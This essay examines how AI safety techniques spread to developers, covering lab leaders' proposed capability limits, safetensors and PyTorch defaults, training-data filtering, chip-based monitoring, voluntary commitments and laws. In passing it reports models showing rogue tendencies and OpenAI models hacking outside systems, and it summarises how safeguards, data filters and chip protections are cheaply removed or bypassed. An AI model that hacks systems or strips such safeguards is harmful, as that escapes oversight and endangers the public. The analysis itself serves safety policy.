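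On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards worked before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) quotes their argument that humans may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is far beyond their understanding. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

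OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to define the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure of the next word fragment as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Developers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1.

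Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected on 4 December that each company measures loss on its own code, so the scores are not comparable. He also argued that if companies could not go further with the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, so a limit based on perplexity would have treated them as equal.

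### Why the leaders changed their position

Arguments alone do not explain why these calls came in 2026. Amodei had heard the arguments by 2011, when he joined a call that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) recorded. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype, compared safety work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or a very different one. By 2023 he had accepted the danger. That year the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies kept building more powerful models for the next three years, so believing in the danger was not enough to make them slow down.

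The leaders had new evidence by 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* reported that Amodei called the "exponential" pace of progress a warning sign. White connects the industry's change of tone to models that increasingly showed the potential to go rogue. This fits what Gates heard in 2022 from some researchers with no interest in alignment, who said they would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

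Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points to commercial interest as a motive for calling for a slowdown. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown would protect its lead, but it could also help OpenAI, which Karpf says was losing, by holding Anthropic back. If commercial interest would explain the same request from either company, it does little to explain why they made it when they did.

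A better test is whether a company gives something up before its rivals do. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If it did, the pause is stronger evidence of a change of mind than any essay, but the public has only the company's word for the disadvantage. Staff may also have pressed for restraint, probably in private, but neither Amodei nor the OpenAI leaders are reported to have credited them.

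### Whether the warnings sped AI up

Outreach may have made the problem worse. In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up general AI. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. There is evidence for parts of this. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference in 2010. Tallinn said in 2011 that he had first learned of the problem from the institute, and he later invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what Google might do with DeepMind. Amodei had himself raised the possibility in the 2011 call, saying that the actions people associate with defusing the bomb might be the ones most likely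 to set it off.

The case against is that the main technical advances came from people with other motives. Academics in Toronto showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognise images. Google researchers working on translation published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Once such systems made money, companies would have invested in them even if nobody had warned about extinction. Altman may also have been teasing Yudkowsky, one of his fiercest critics.

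The warnings probably brought the race forward, but nobody knows whether by months or years. They also affected who leads it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose founders took the warnings seriously, rank highest in the Future of Life Institute's safety ratings. Without the warnings, the race might have started somewhat later, with less careful companies in the lead.

Persuading developers is difficult partly because warning them about AI means telling them that it will be enormously powerful as well as dangerous. A listener who cares only about power or profit can believe both claims and decide to build it because of the first.

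### Reaching the people around a developer

Explaining the danger tells nothing new to a developer who already accepts it and does not mind it, but advocates can still appeal to the people that developer depends on. Ruthenis's *Reshaping the AI Industry* suggests asking governments to regulate, cloud companies to refuse very large computing jobs that no safety committee has approved, and investors to withdraw their money. Ruthenis regarded this mostly as a fallback. A campaign could produce a badly aimed law or a committee that approves everything, and it would antagonise the researchers whom other advocates were trying to befriend.

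Employees have the most direct influence, because they can refuse to do the work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025. Employees can also use their power for other ends. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Employees will have less leverage as AI does more of their work.

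Investors and customers can make safety a condition of their money, which gives even an indifferent company a reason to listen. They can't put this pressure on a founder who is rich enough to pay for everything and gives the model away. A founder who also welcomes the replacement of humanity by AI can hire people who agree. But even this founder needs chips and software, and will probably start from a model that someone else has trained.

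## Building safety into shared software, base models and chips

If a supplier of software, base models or chips builds a safety technique into its product, a developer who would never have added the technique may still leave it in place.

The filter from the earlier example shows why. It costs $2 million a year but is worth only $1.5 million to an indifferent developer, who therefore refuses to install it. If the filter comes built in, the developer compares the cost of removing it with the $0.5 million a year that removal would save.

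| Developer | Yearly gain from removing the filter | If removal costs $100,000 | If removal costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares slightly (*v* = 0.01) | None (it would lose $0.5m) | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Indifferent (*v* = 0) | $0.5m | Removes it | Keeps it |
| Hostile (*v* = −0.02) | $2.5m | Removes it | Removes it |

Removing a filter takes engineers' time and risks breaking something. A developer who has never noticed the filter won't try to remove it. But making the filter harder to remove helps only up to a point, because a developer can always switch to a supplier whose product comes without it.

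### Goertzel and Pitt's plan for open-source AI

A year before Wei Dai made his objection, two developers of OpenCog were already thinking about what to build into a system that anyone could copy. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubted that anybody could guarantee the behaviour of an AI far more intelligent than people. They looked for ways to improve the odds instead:

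1. Design the AI so that it can learn every kind of ethical knowledge, from abstract principles to sympathy.
2. Teach it ethics by example and conversation, in stages, much as people teach children.
3. Give it a stable hierarchy of goals.
4. Keep its early self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.
5. Connect it to the internet and to a wide range of people.
6. Build online tools that help people with opposed values find common ground, which could then guide the AI's goals.
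7. Create a community of AIs that can correct a member that goes wrong.
8. Develop the software and the theory of its ethics together.
9. Start serious work early, while slow computers keep progress gradual.

Someone who copied OpenCog would inherit its goal system and its capacity for ethical learning, since both are part of the program. But whoever ran the copy would control its teaching and the pace of its development.

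Goertzel and Pitt also suggested a precaution in case somebody tried to remove the AI's main goals. The goals would be tied into a network of related concepts, which might keep influencing the AI in much the same way after the goals were removed.

Goertzel and Pitt knew that terrorists could copy the project and build something dangerous. But terrorist groups made little use of the many kinds of dangerous knowledge already public, apparently because few of their members could turn it into working systems. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that they couldn't put a number on this. They didn't think secrecy was reliable either, since outsiders could seize a closed project or a member could defect. They worried more that better tools and faster computers would let "parties relatively unconcerned with ethics" rush ahead, which was one reason they wanted to start early.

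The plan never had a real test, because today's leading systems do not run on OpenCog. The software that developers do share has made one kind of safety nearly universal, but it is much less ambitious than anything on the list.

### Model files that cannot run hidden code

A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, which developers save in a file and share. For years most of them used pickle, a format that comes with the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, which the computer carries out when it opens the file. An attacker could therefore hide a program in a model file and take over the machine of anyone who loaded it.

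Hugging Face, which runs the largest website for sharing models, released a replacement called safetensors in 2022. A safetensors file contains only a description of the data and then the numbers, so it has no code to run. A program can also use the numbers straight from the disk, or read a few of them without loading the rest, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*. An outside security firm audited the format in 2023, and that November Hugging Face's main software library began saving models in it by default. It is now the default format on the website, and tens of thousands of models use it. Hugging Face handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026).

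Developers were less keen when they had to do something themselves. Hugging Face offers a tool that converts old model files to safetensors, but somebody must then approve the result. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that people had used the tool on 35,094 repositories, which are folders of model files. Hugging Face's own staff completed 93% of their conversions, while other developers left 84.3% of theirs waiting for approval. The study concludes that these developers either did not trust the tool or did not want it. One of them questioned the point of safetensors itself.

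PyTorch, a free framework for building neural networks, protected many of the people who never switched by changing a default. Its standard command for loading a model used to run any code in a pickle file. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced in November 2024 that the command would accept only a restricted set of contents unless the user chose otherwise. The notice mentioned an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who had attacked large computing clusters. PyTorch had warned users of the change since version 2.4, and the new default arrived with version 2.6 in January 2025. PyTorch acknowledged that the change would break some older programs.

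PyTorch's developers later changed another risky behavior in the same way. The software could previously download and run code from an unfamiliar source after showing only a warning. According to the release notes in *pypi torch 2.11.0*, the user must now confirm first.

A user can turn off the safer loading with a single setting, but the default stays in use because hardly anyone gains by removing it. Safetensors users lose no speed, and most people who load an ordinary model will never notice PyTorch's new rule. A few maintainers chose the default for everybody, including people who had never heard of the danger.

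Shared software also spreads repairs. In January 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, described how a malicious file could corrupt a computer's memory, and perhaps run code, even in PyTorch's safer mode. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0, and users get the fix when they update.

The success of safetensors is weaker evidence that techniques for protecting the public will spread. The main victim of a malicious model file is the developer who opens it, so even a selfish developer wants protection. In the formula for adoption, safetensors mostly reduces the developer's own losses, *L*. The format also works equally well for a model that helps people build weapons.

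### Tools that developers have to choose

Developers can also get free tools that protect other people, but most do nothing until somebody installs them. Meta gives away Llama Guard, a model that reads a chatbot's inputs and outputs and flags the harmful ones. Britain's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a program for testing models. The first Llama Guard had seven billion parameters, so a small company that used it might have to run a second model as large as its chatbot. Testing takes less computing, but someone must decide what to test and what to do if the model fails.

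For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who build products on other companies' models, and surveyed another 86, about how they handle such decisions. They also compared the answers with 874 cases in a public database of AI incidents.

These developers said that they cared. In the survey, 97% rated the risks in the data they use to adapt a model as very or extremely important, and 87% said the same about malicious use of their software. What the 16 interviewees reported doing was more uneven:

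- 14 tested the safety of their models, though some of them only tried a few questions by hand;
- 7 filtered what went into or came out of the model, and one of these used Llama Guard;
- 5 looked into the base model's properties and risks;
- 8 relied on the companies that supply models to follow good safety practice.

One interviewee described disclaimers in the documentation as a way around responsibility for safety failures, which is a cheap form of nominal adoption.

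In the survey, 84% agreed that poor documentation of models and data was a challenge, and 83% said the same of a shortage of staff. The trade-off between performance and safety had the lowest figure of the 11 challenges listed, at 64%. Many of these developers seem to belong to the group that lacks skill or money, and they have the most to gain from a protection that somebody else has already set up.

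The survey also suggests that developers underestimate irresponsible or unintended use. They rated it the least important of eight concerns, but Gao and colleagues found it in 30.9% of the incidents and malicious use in 27.7%.

This sample, like those in the studies of outreach, probably includes few indifferent developers, because the researchers had to contact 667 people through Hugging Face to get 13 of their interviews. The developers also described their own work, and nobody checked their answers. If even these volunteers often leave safety to their suppliers, less interested developers probably do so at least as often.

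### What a product inherits from its base model

How much safety a product gets from its supplier depends on how the supplier provides the model. A company that rents a model over the internet inherits the model's safety training and any filters and monitoring that the supplier runs on its own servers. The company can try to get around these protections, but it can't delete them.

A company that downloads an open-weight model, such as one of DeepSeek's, gets only the protections built into the model, not the provider's filters. It can also undo much of the model's safety training at little cost.

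One determined person can remove a model's safeguards for everybody else. People already share altered versions of popular models that no longer refuse requests, so an indifferent developer who finds refusals annoying can download one. The original still has an advantage, because developers usually find it first and the documentation describes it.

Careless developers can also remove a safeguard by accident. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a leading safeguard that disrupts a trained model's processing of dangerous material. The safeguard rapidly stopped working after further training that had nothing to do with biology. Many companies use further training to adapt models to their own business, so some may be removing safeguards without knowing it.

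A model trained to refuse a question about a pathogen may still contain the answer. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the text the model is first trained on, so that the knowledge isn't there to recover.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and his co-authors trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. Some of the models learned from everything in the collection and others from a filtered version. The filter had two stages:

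1. A simple program searched each document for terms associated with biological threats and passed about nine documents in ten without further checks.
2. A small AI model read the remaining documents and removed those that it judged dangerous.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document the search flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main part of training. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

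The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test just by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. On a stricter version, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

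O'Brien and colleagues also tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The protection lasted more than ten times as long as safeguards that developers add after training.

Removing whole documents from training data discards a lot of harmless text and can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the models' ability in the rest of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced ability in biology less than removing documents did.

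Filtering worked better as the models grew. At the largest size, training on unfiltered data would have taken only 1/7,000 of the computing to match the token-filtered model on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. The largest token-filtered model scored about the same as random guessing on two medical exams, and its written answers to health questions were correct a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. It also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than the unfiltered model, so developers can use filtering and refusal training together.

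The factor of 7,000 measures how much learning the filter prevented. It does not measure the effort needed to restore the knowledge, which may be far lower. When Rathi and Radford tried to restore the medical ability, filtering was about ten times as robust as a leading method for removing knowledge from a trained model.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later estimated the cost in dollars in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They studied models that learn from protein sequences roughly as a chatbot learns from text. Such models are useful in medicine but could also help somebody design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained versions from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

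The filter mainly affected predictions about viral proteins. Larger models are normally better at predicting how a mutation affects a protein. The filtered models gained 99% of this improvement for ordinary proteins but only 36% for viral ones. However, most of the lost ability concerned a single family of viruses, and the filter made hardly any difference for some other families.

It was also cheap to reverse. Restoring the lost ability took more computing for larger models, but it cost only about $80 even for a model with 3 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

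This estimate fits what O'Brien and his co-authors found, since a safeguard ten times as resistant as a very weak one can still be easy to overcome. They concede that anyone who can retrain a model briefly could easily do it for longer. They have more hope that attackers will struggle to get the data. The harmless biology questions and texts they used, along with similar material on other subjects, had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Filtering therefore offers the most protection when the missing knowledge is hard to find, and much less when an attacker can easily collect the data that the developer left out.

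Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a dangerous fact that someone supplies in a document. *Deep Ignorance* reports that adding a safeguard after training reduced this problem, but that no combination of filtering and safeguards it tested withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied documents. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for bad conduct. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into producing it, perhaps because rudeness requires no specialised facts and a model needs some idea of bad behaviour to avoid it.

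Some upstream developers already filter their training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Several leading companies have said that they also filter the text they use to train their chatbots. But when *Deep Ignorance* appeared in 2025, none of these companies had explained exactly what they removed or how well it worked, so a downstream developer could not tell how much protection it was inheriting.

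Whoever trains the base model pays for filtering. At 0.83% of computing, the two-stage filter would add about $830,000 to a training run that cost $100 million. The percentage would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, because checking the text takes the same amount of computing regardless of the model's size. An indifferent upstream developer may still refuse to pay, particularly if some of its customers are biologists who want the missing knowledge. The developer can keep those customers by training a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a small set of parameters, then giving trusted users the whole model and everybody else a copy without those parameters.

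### Chips that report, meter or refuse

Anyone can copy software or a trained model, but very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Nvidia designs most of the chips that leading developers use, and relies on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make the most advanced ones. A safeguard built into a chip would reach every developer that buys the chip, even one that trains its own models and writes its own software. There are three main proposals for such safeguards.

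The simplest chip-based measure is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. The check helps a government find out whether chips have reached a buyer it wanted to exclude, but it doesn't make an AI safer.

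A chip could also keep a record of its work. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's account of its work. The inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. Suppose a rule applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a developer would need about 29,000 of them to reach that threshold in a hundred days. If 29,000 of a country's million chips had taken part in a secret training run, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

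The strongest proposals would have the chip itself enforce a limit. A chip might slow down unless a regulator regularly renewed its licence. Or it might connect at high speed only to a fixed group of other chips, which would stop its owner from building a giant cluster. In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues described a more flexible design, in which a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant case would check each job against agreed rules.

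Some of the parts exist. Recent Nvidia chips hold secret keys and can prove they are genuine and running approved internal software. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could help customers verify where their chips were, starting with the Blackwell generation. Customers choose whether to install it, so it is more like Llama Guard than PyTorch's loading rule. Systems for metering and licensing large training runs are still mostly designs and prototypes.

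Nvidia has also sold chips with cruder, fixed limits. To comply with American export rules, it made versions for China with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of these in 2024, and its engineers wrote software to make the most of the slower connections. A fixed limit slows a hospital as much as a weapons laboratory, and a skilled developer can recover part of the lost speed.

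Even some people who want safer AI object to these proposals, because location reports and usage records could expose a company's secrets or help a government watch its critics. Storing only fingerprints reduces this danger, but someone still has to decide who may demand the records and for what purpose.

Attackers could also exploit a remote off switch. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that such a switch would give hackers and hostile governments a way to disable important systems. Chinese officials had summoned the company a few days earlier to ask whether one of its chips contained a back door. A chip that only reports its location is much less dangerous than one that outsiders can turn off, but a suspicious buyer may not believe that is all it does.

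The owner of a chip can also take as long as they like to attack it. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. They used this to undermine the guarantees of Nvidia's protected AI systems, which depend partly on those processors. However, physical attacks have to be repeated on each chip. If tampering cost $1,000 per chip, a developer with 29,000 chips would pay $29 million. This would deter a small company, but it is only about 3% of the price of the chips if they cost $30,000 each.

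A flaw in the software is worse, because one person can find it and share it with everyone. In 2021, Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, the company accidentally released software that lifted the limit on one of the cards. Miners stood to make money by removing the limit, so people kept trying, and the following year a mining company published a program that restored full speed on most of the cards.

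Millions of AI chips already in use lack the newer protections, and their makers can add only some of these protections through updates. This problem shrinks with time. If the world's total computing power doubled every year, today's chips would supply about 3% of it in five years, even if they all still worked. They would supply a larger share if the decisive AI systems arrived sooner.

Restrictions that make American chips less attractive may also push buyers toward suppliers outside American control, such as Huawei, which makes AI chips in China. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia products after the dispute over back doors. A developer who can do the same work on a Huawei chip can avoid an American chip's safeguard for, at most, the extra cost of switching.

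Defaults can therefore work very well on developers who are careless, short of staff or indifferent, because these developers gain little by removing a protection and may never notice it. Defaults fail against a developer who is willing to pay to remove them, whether that costs $80 in computing or $29 million in tampering. They also depend on a supplier that wants to provide them. Hugging Face had good commercial reasons to make model files safe to open, but Nvidia has much less reason to sell a chip that reports on its owner, and would probably do so for every customer only if a government required it.

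## Requiring safety by agreement, law and liability

A government can give an unwilling developer a reason to use a safety technique by making refusal expensive. In the earlier example, an indifferent developer refuses a filter because using it would cost the company $500,000 a year. A fine changes that decision if its size multiplied by the yearly chance of getting caught exceeds $500,000. If that chance is 10%, the fine has to exceed $5 million.

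Developers can also bind themselves with a public promise, and courts can make them pay for the harm they do. How well these measures work depends on exactly what the developer must do, who checks, and what the developer loses by refusing.

### Public promises

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short document about the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump, on the same day, ordered federal agencies to use for AI. These are almost certainly the same document, because the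 date, signatories and terms match.

Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
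3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The document set no dates. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

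| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

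The last item is weaker than the others because the companies will only "aim" to hold that meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor also has no deadline for finishing the audit.

A company that breaks these promises faces no set penalty. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody had announced any means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies also face no penalty for not signing, and neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. An executive order from June 2026 similarly lets companies give national security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models, but the agencies cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The task force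 took a sterner tone in October, when it told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", as quoted in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

The promises could still make a difference inside a company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Employees with such a warning would be more likely to be heeded if they could take it to a board committee whose job was to hear it. This helps most where some people in the company already care, and does little where the board is as indifferent as the executives.

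### How well companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the White House, including to have outsiders test their models and to protect the models' parameters from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting parameters, where eleven scored zero. Those scores may partly reflect secrecy, since publishing details of their defences could help thieves.

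Around the time of a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies made a more specific promise, to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Twenty eventually signed. By December 2025, twelve companies had such a framework, according to the evaluation group METR. Google was one of them, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety report, which it published some weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, but it faced no penalty beyond the bad publicity.

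More than half of the Seoul signatories did what they had promised, at some cost and with no legal duty, so complete cynicism about voluntary promises isn't justified. But because signing is voluntary, the sample leaves out the developers who matter most here, and even the signatories kept their promises unevenly. A company can also rewrite a promise that becomes inconvenient, as leading developers have done with their pledges to pause.

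A company's promise can become legally enforceable. American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, and the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false statement about safety as one, though Trump did not mention the commission when listing the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Publicly traded companies also risk lawsuits from investors if they misdescribe their safety work. Both threats make it risky to lie about a safety technique, but a company can avoid them by making no promises.

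### Duties to disclose and duties to act

Laws differ in whether they make a developer use a safety technique or only say what it does. The main rules for general-purpose AI mix the two:

| Rule | Whom the main duties cover | What they must disclose | What they must do | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Technical documents, a summary of training data, serious incidents | Test models, reduce large-scale risks, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) |
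| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents within 15 days | Follow their own framework | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | Follow their own framework | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
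| China's rules on generative AI | Companies that offer it to the public in mainland China | A registration with the regulator, and labels on AI-made content | Screen training data and keep the model from producing forbidden content | Fines and suspension of the service | August 2023 |

California requires a company to say how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then to do what it said. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and employees who report dangers have legal protection. But the law requires no particular safeguard, and the state can punish a company under it for breaking its commitments but not for making weak ones. A careful company that promises a lot therefore takes a bigger legal risk than a careless company that promises little.

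New York came closer to requiring safety itself. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

The EU's rules go further and require developers of the largest models to reduce the risks they find. A developer can show that it has complied by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta declined, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that refuses the code is still bound by the Act and has to persuade the EU's regulators in some other way that it has complied.

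The EU's fines can also be much larger than California's. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue up to $300 million. If breaking the rules saved the company $500,000 a year, that fine would deter it even if the chance of paying were only one in 500. A single $1 million fine in California would deter it only if the chance were above 50%.

China's rules are the clearest case of a government making developers use a technique. A company must satisfy the regulator that its chatbot is safe before launching it to the public. Under technical requirements from 2024, the company must exclude sources with too much illegal material from its training data. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. By the end of 2025, more than 700 services had registered. The rules mostly cover political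 and social dangers, such as content that undermines the state or promotes discrimination, and a company has to filter for these even if it doesn't care about them.

This is evidence against Wei Dai's prediction. A state that controls access to its market can make nearly every commercial chatbot in it use a filter, whatever the developers think. But it also suggests that compulsion works narrowly, since many of the same companies published almost no results from tests for other dangers.

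The United States has no comparable federal law. Trump opposes new AI legislation, and Congress cannot agree on any, although some members have tried to override the states' AI laws. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers the proposals of an earlier congressional task force "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. The September document allows that turning its four layers into law may make sense "over time".

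### When a weak rule lowers safety

A safety rule can leave products less safe than no rule would. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this happens when one developer builds a base model and another company adapts it. In their simplest example:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, for one company or both.
2. The upstream developer makes a base model with safety *u*, which costs it *u*².
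3. The downstream company raises the safety to *f*, which costs it (*f* − *u*)².
4. Buyers pay more for a safer product. The revenue equals *f*, and the two companies share it.

Suppose the upstream developer and the downstream company share the revenue equally. If the upstream developer supplies a safety level of *u* and the finished product has a safety level of *f*, the upstream developer's profit is *f*/2 − *u*² and the downstream company's is *f*/2 − (*f* − *u*)². With no rule, the downstream company earns the most by adding 0.25 to whatever level it receives. The upstream developer earns the most by supplying 0.25, so the product ends up with a safety level of 0.5.

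Now the regulator requires the downstream company to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, which is lower than the product's level before the rule. The upstream developer no longer has to do anything to make the product safe, because the law makes the downstream company do it. The downstream company spends 0.2401 to earn 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The upstream developer earns the same 0.245 and has no costs.

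| Minimum safety required | Upstream developer supplies | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38, downstream only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49, downstream only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1, downstream only | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is the paper's worked example, in which the companies bargain over their shares and final safety is the same as with an equal split. The row for 0.38 follows from the formulas for an equal split and shows that the loss can be much larger. With that split, any downstream minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety to that minimum, while a lower one has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak downstream rule will reduce safety however the companies divide the revenue, as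 long as each gets a share.

Both companies do better under the last rule than under none. Each would like the other to spend more on safety, but the downstream company moves last and would break any agreement to spend more once the upstream developer had done so. A law that binds both solves this problem, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

The effect depends on the upstream developer spending something on safety before the rule takes effect. That is realistic for safety that buyers will pay for. An indifferent developer spends little to protect strangers from a catastrophe, so a weak rule about catastrophes has less spending to displace. The model also assumes that everyone obeys the rule.

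In Tsoy's later model of safety spending, by contrast, a minimum standard for downstream products doesn't reduce what companies invest in safety, and under some conditions it makes the upstream developer invest more. Tsoy acknowledges that the standard may do harm under other conditions. The results probably differ because of when the companies bargain. In Laufer's model, they agree on how to share the revenue before anyone does the work, so an upstream developer that does little still keeps its share. In Tsoy's, they bargain over the fee after seeing the base model, and they value it more if it saves them trouble with the regulator.

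Tsoy also considers a rule that sets a minimum for the upstream developer and uses audits to enforce it. Downstream firms respond by doing less. Suppose that each firm wants the equivalent of 100 of its own safety examples, and that upstream examples count only as their square root:

- With 2,500 upstream examples, worth 50, the firm adds 50 of its own.
- If the law requires 6,400, worth 80, the firm adds 20, and the product is no safer than before.
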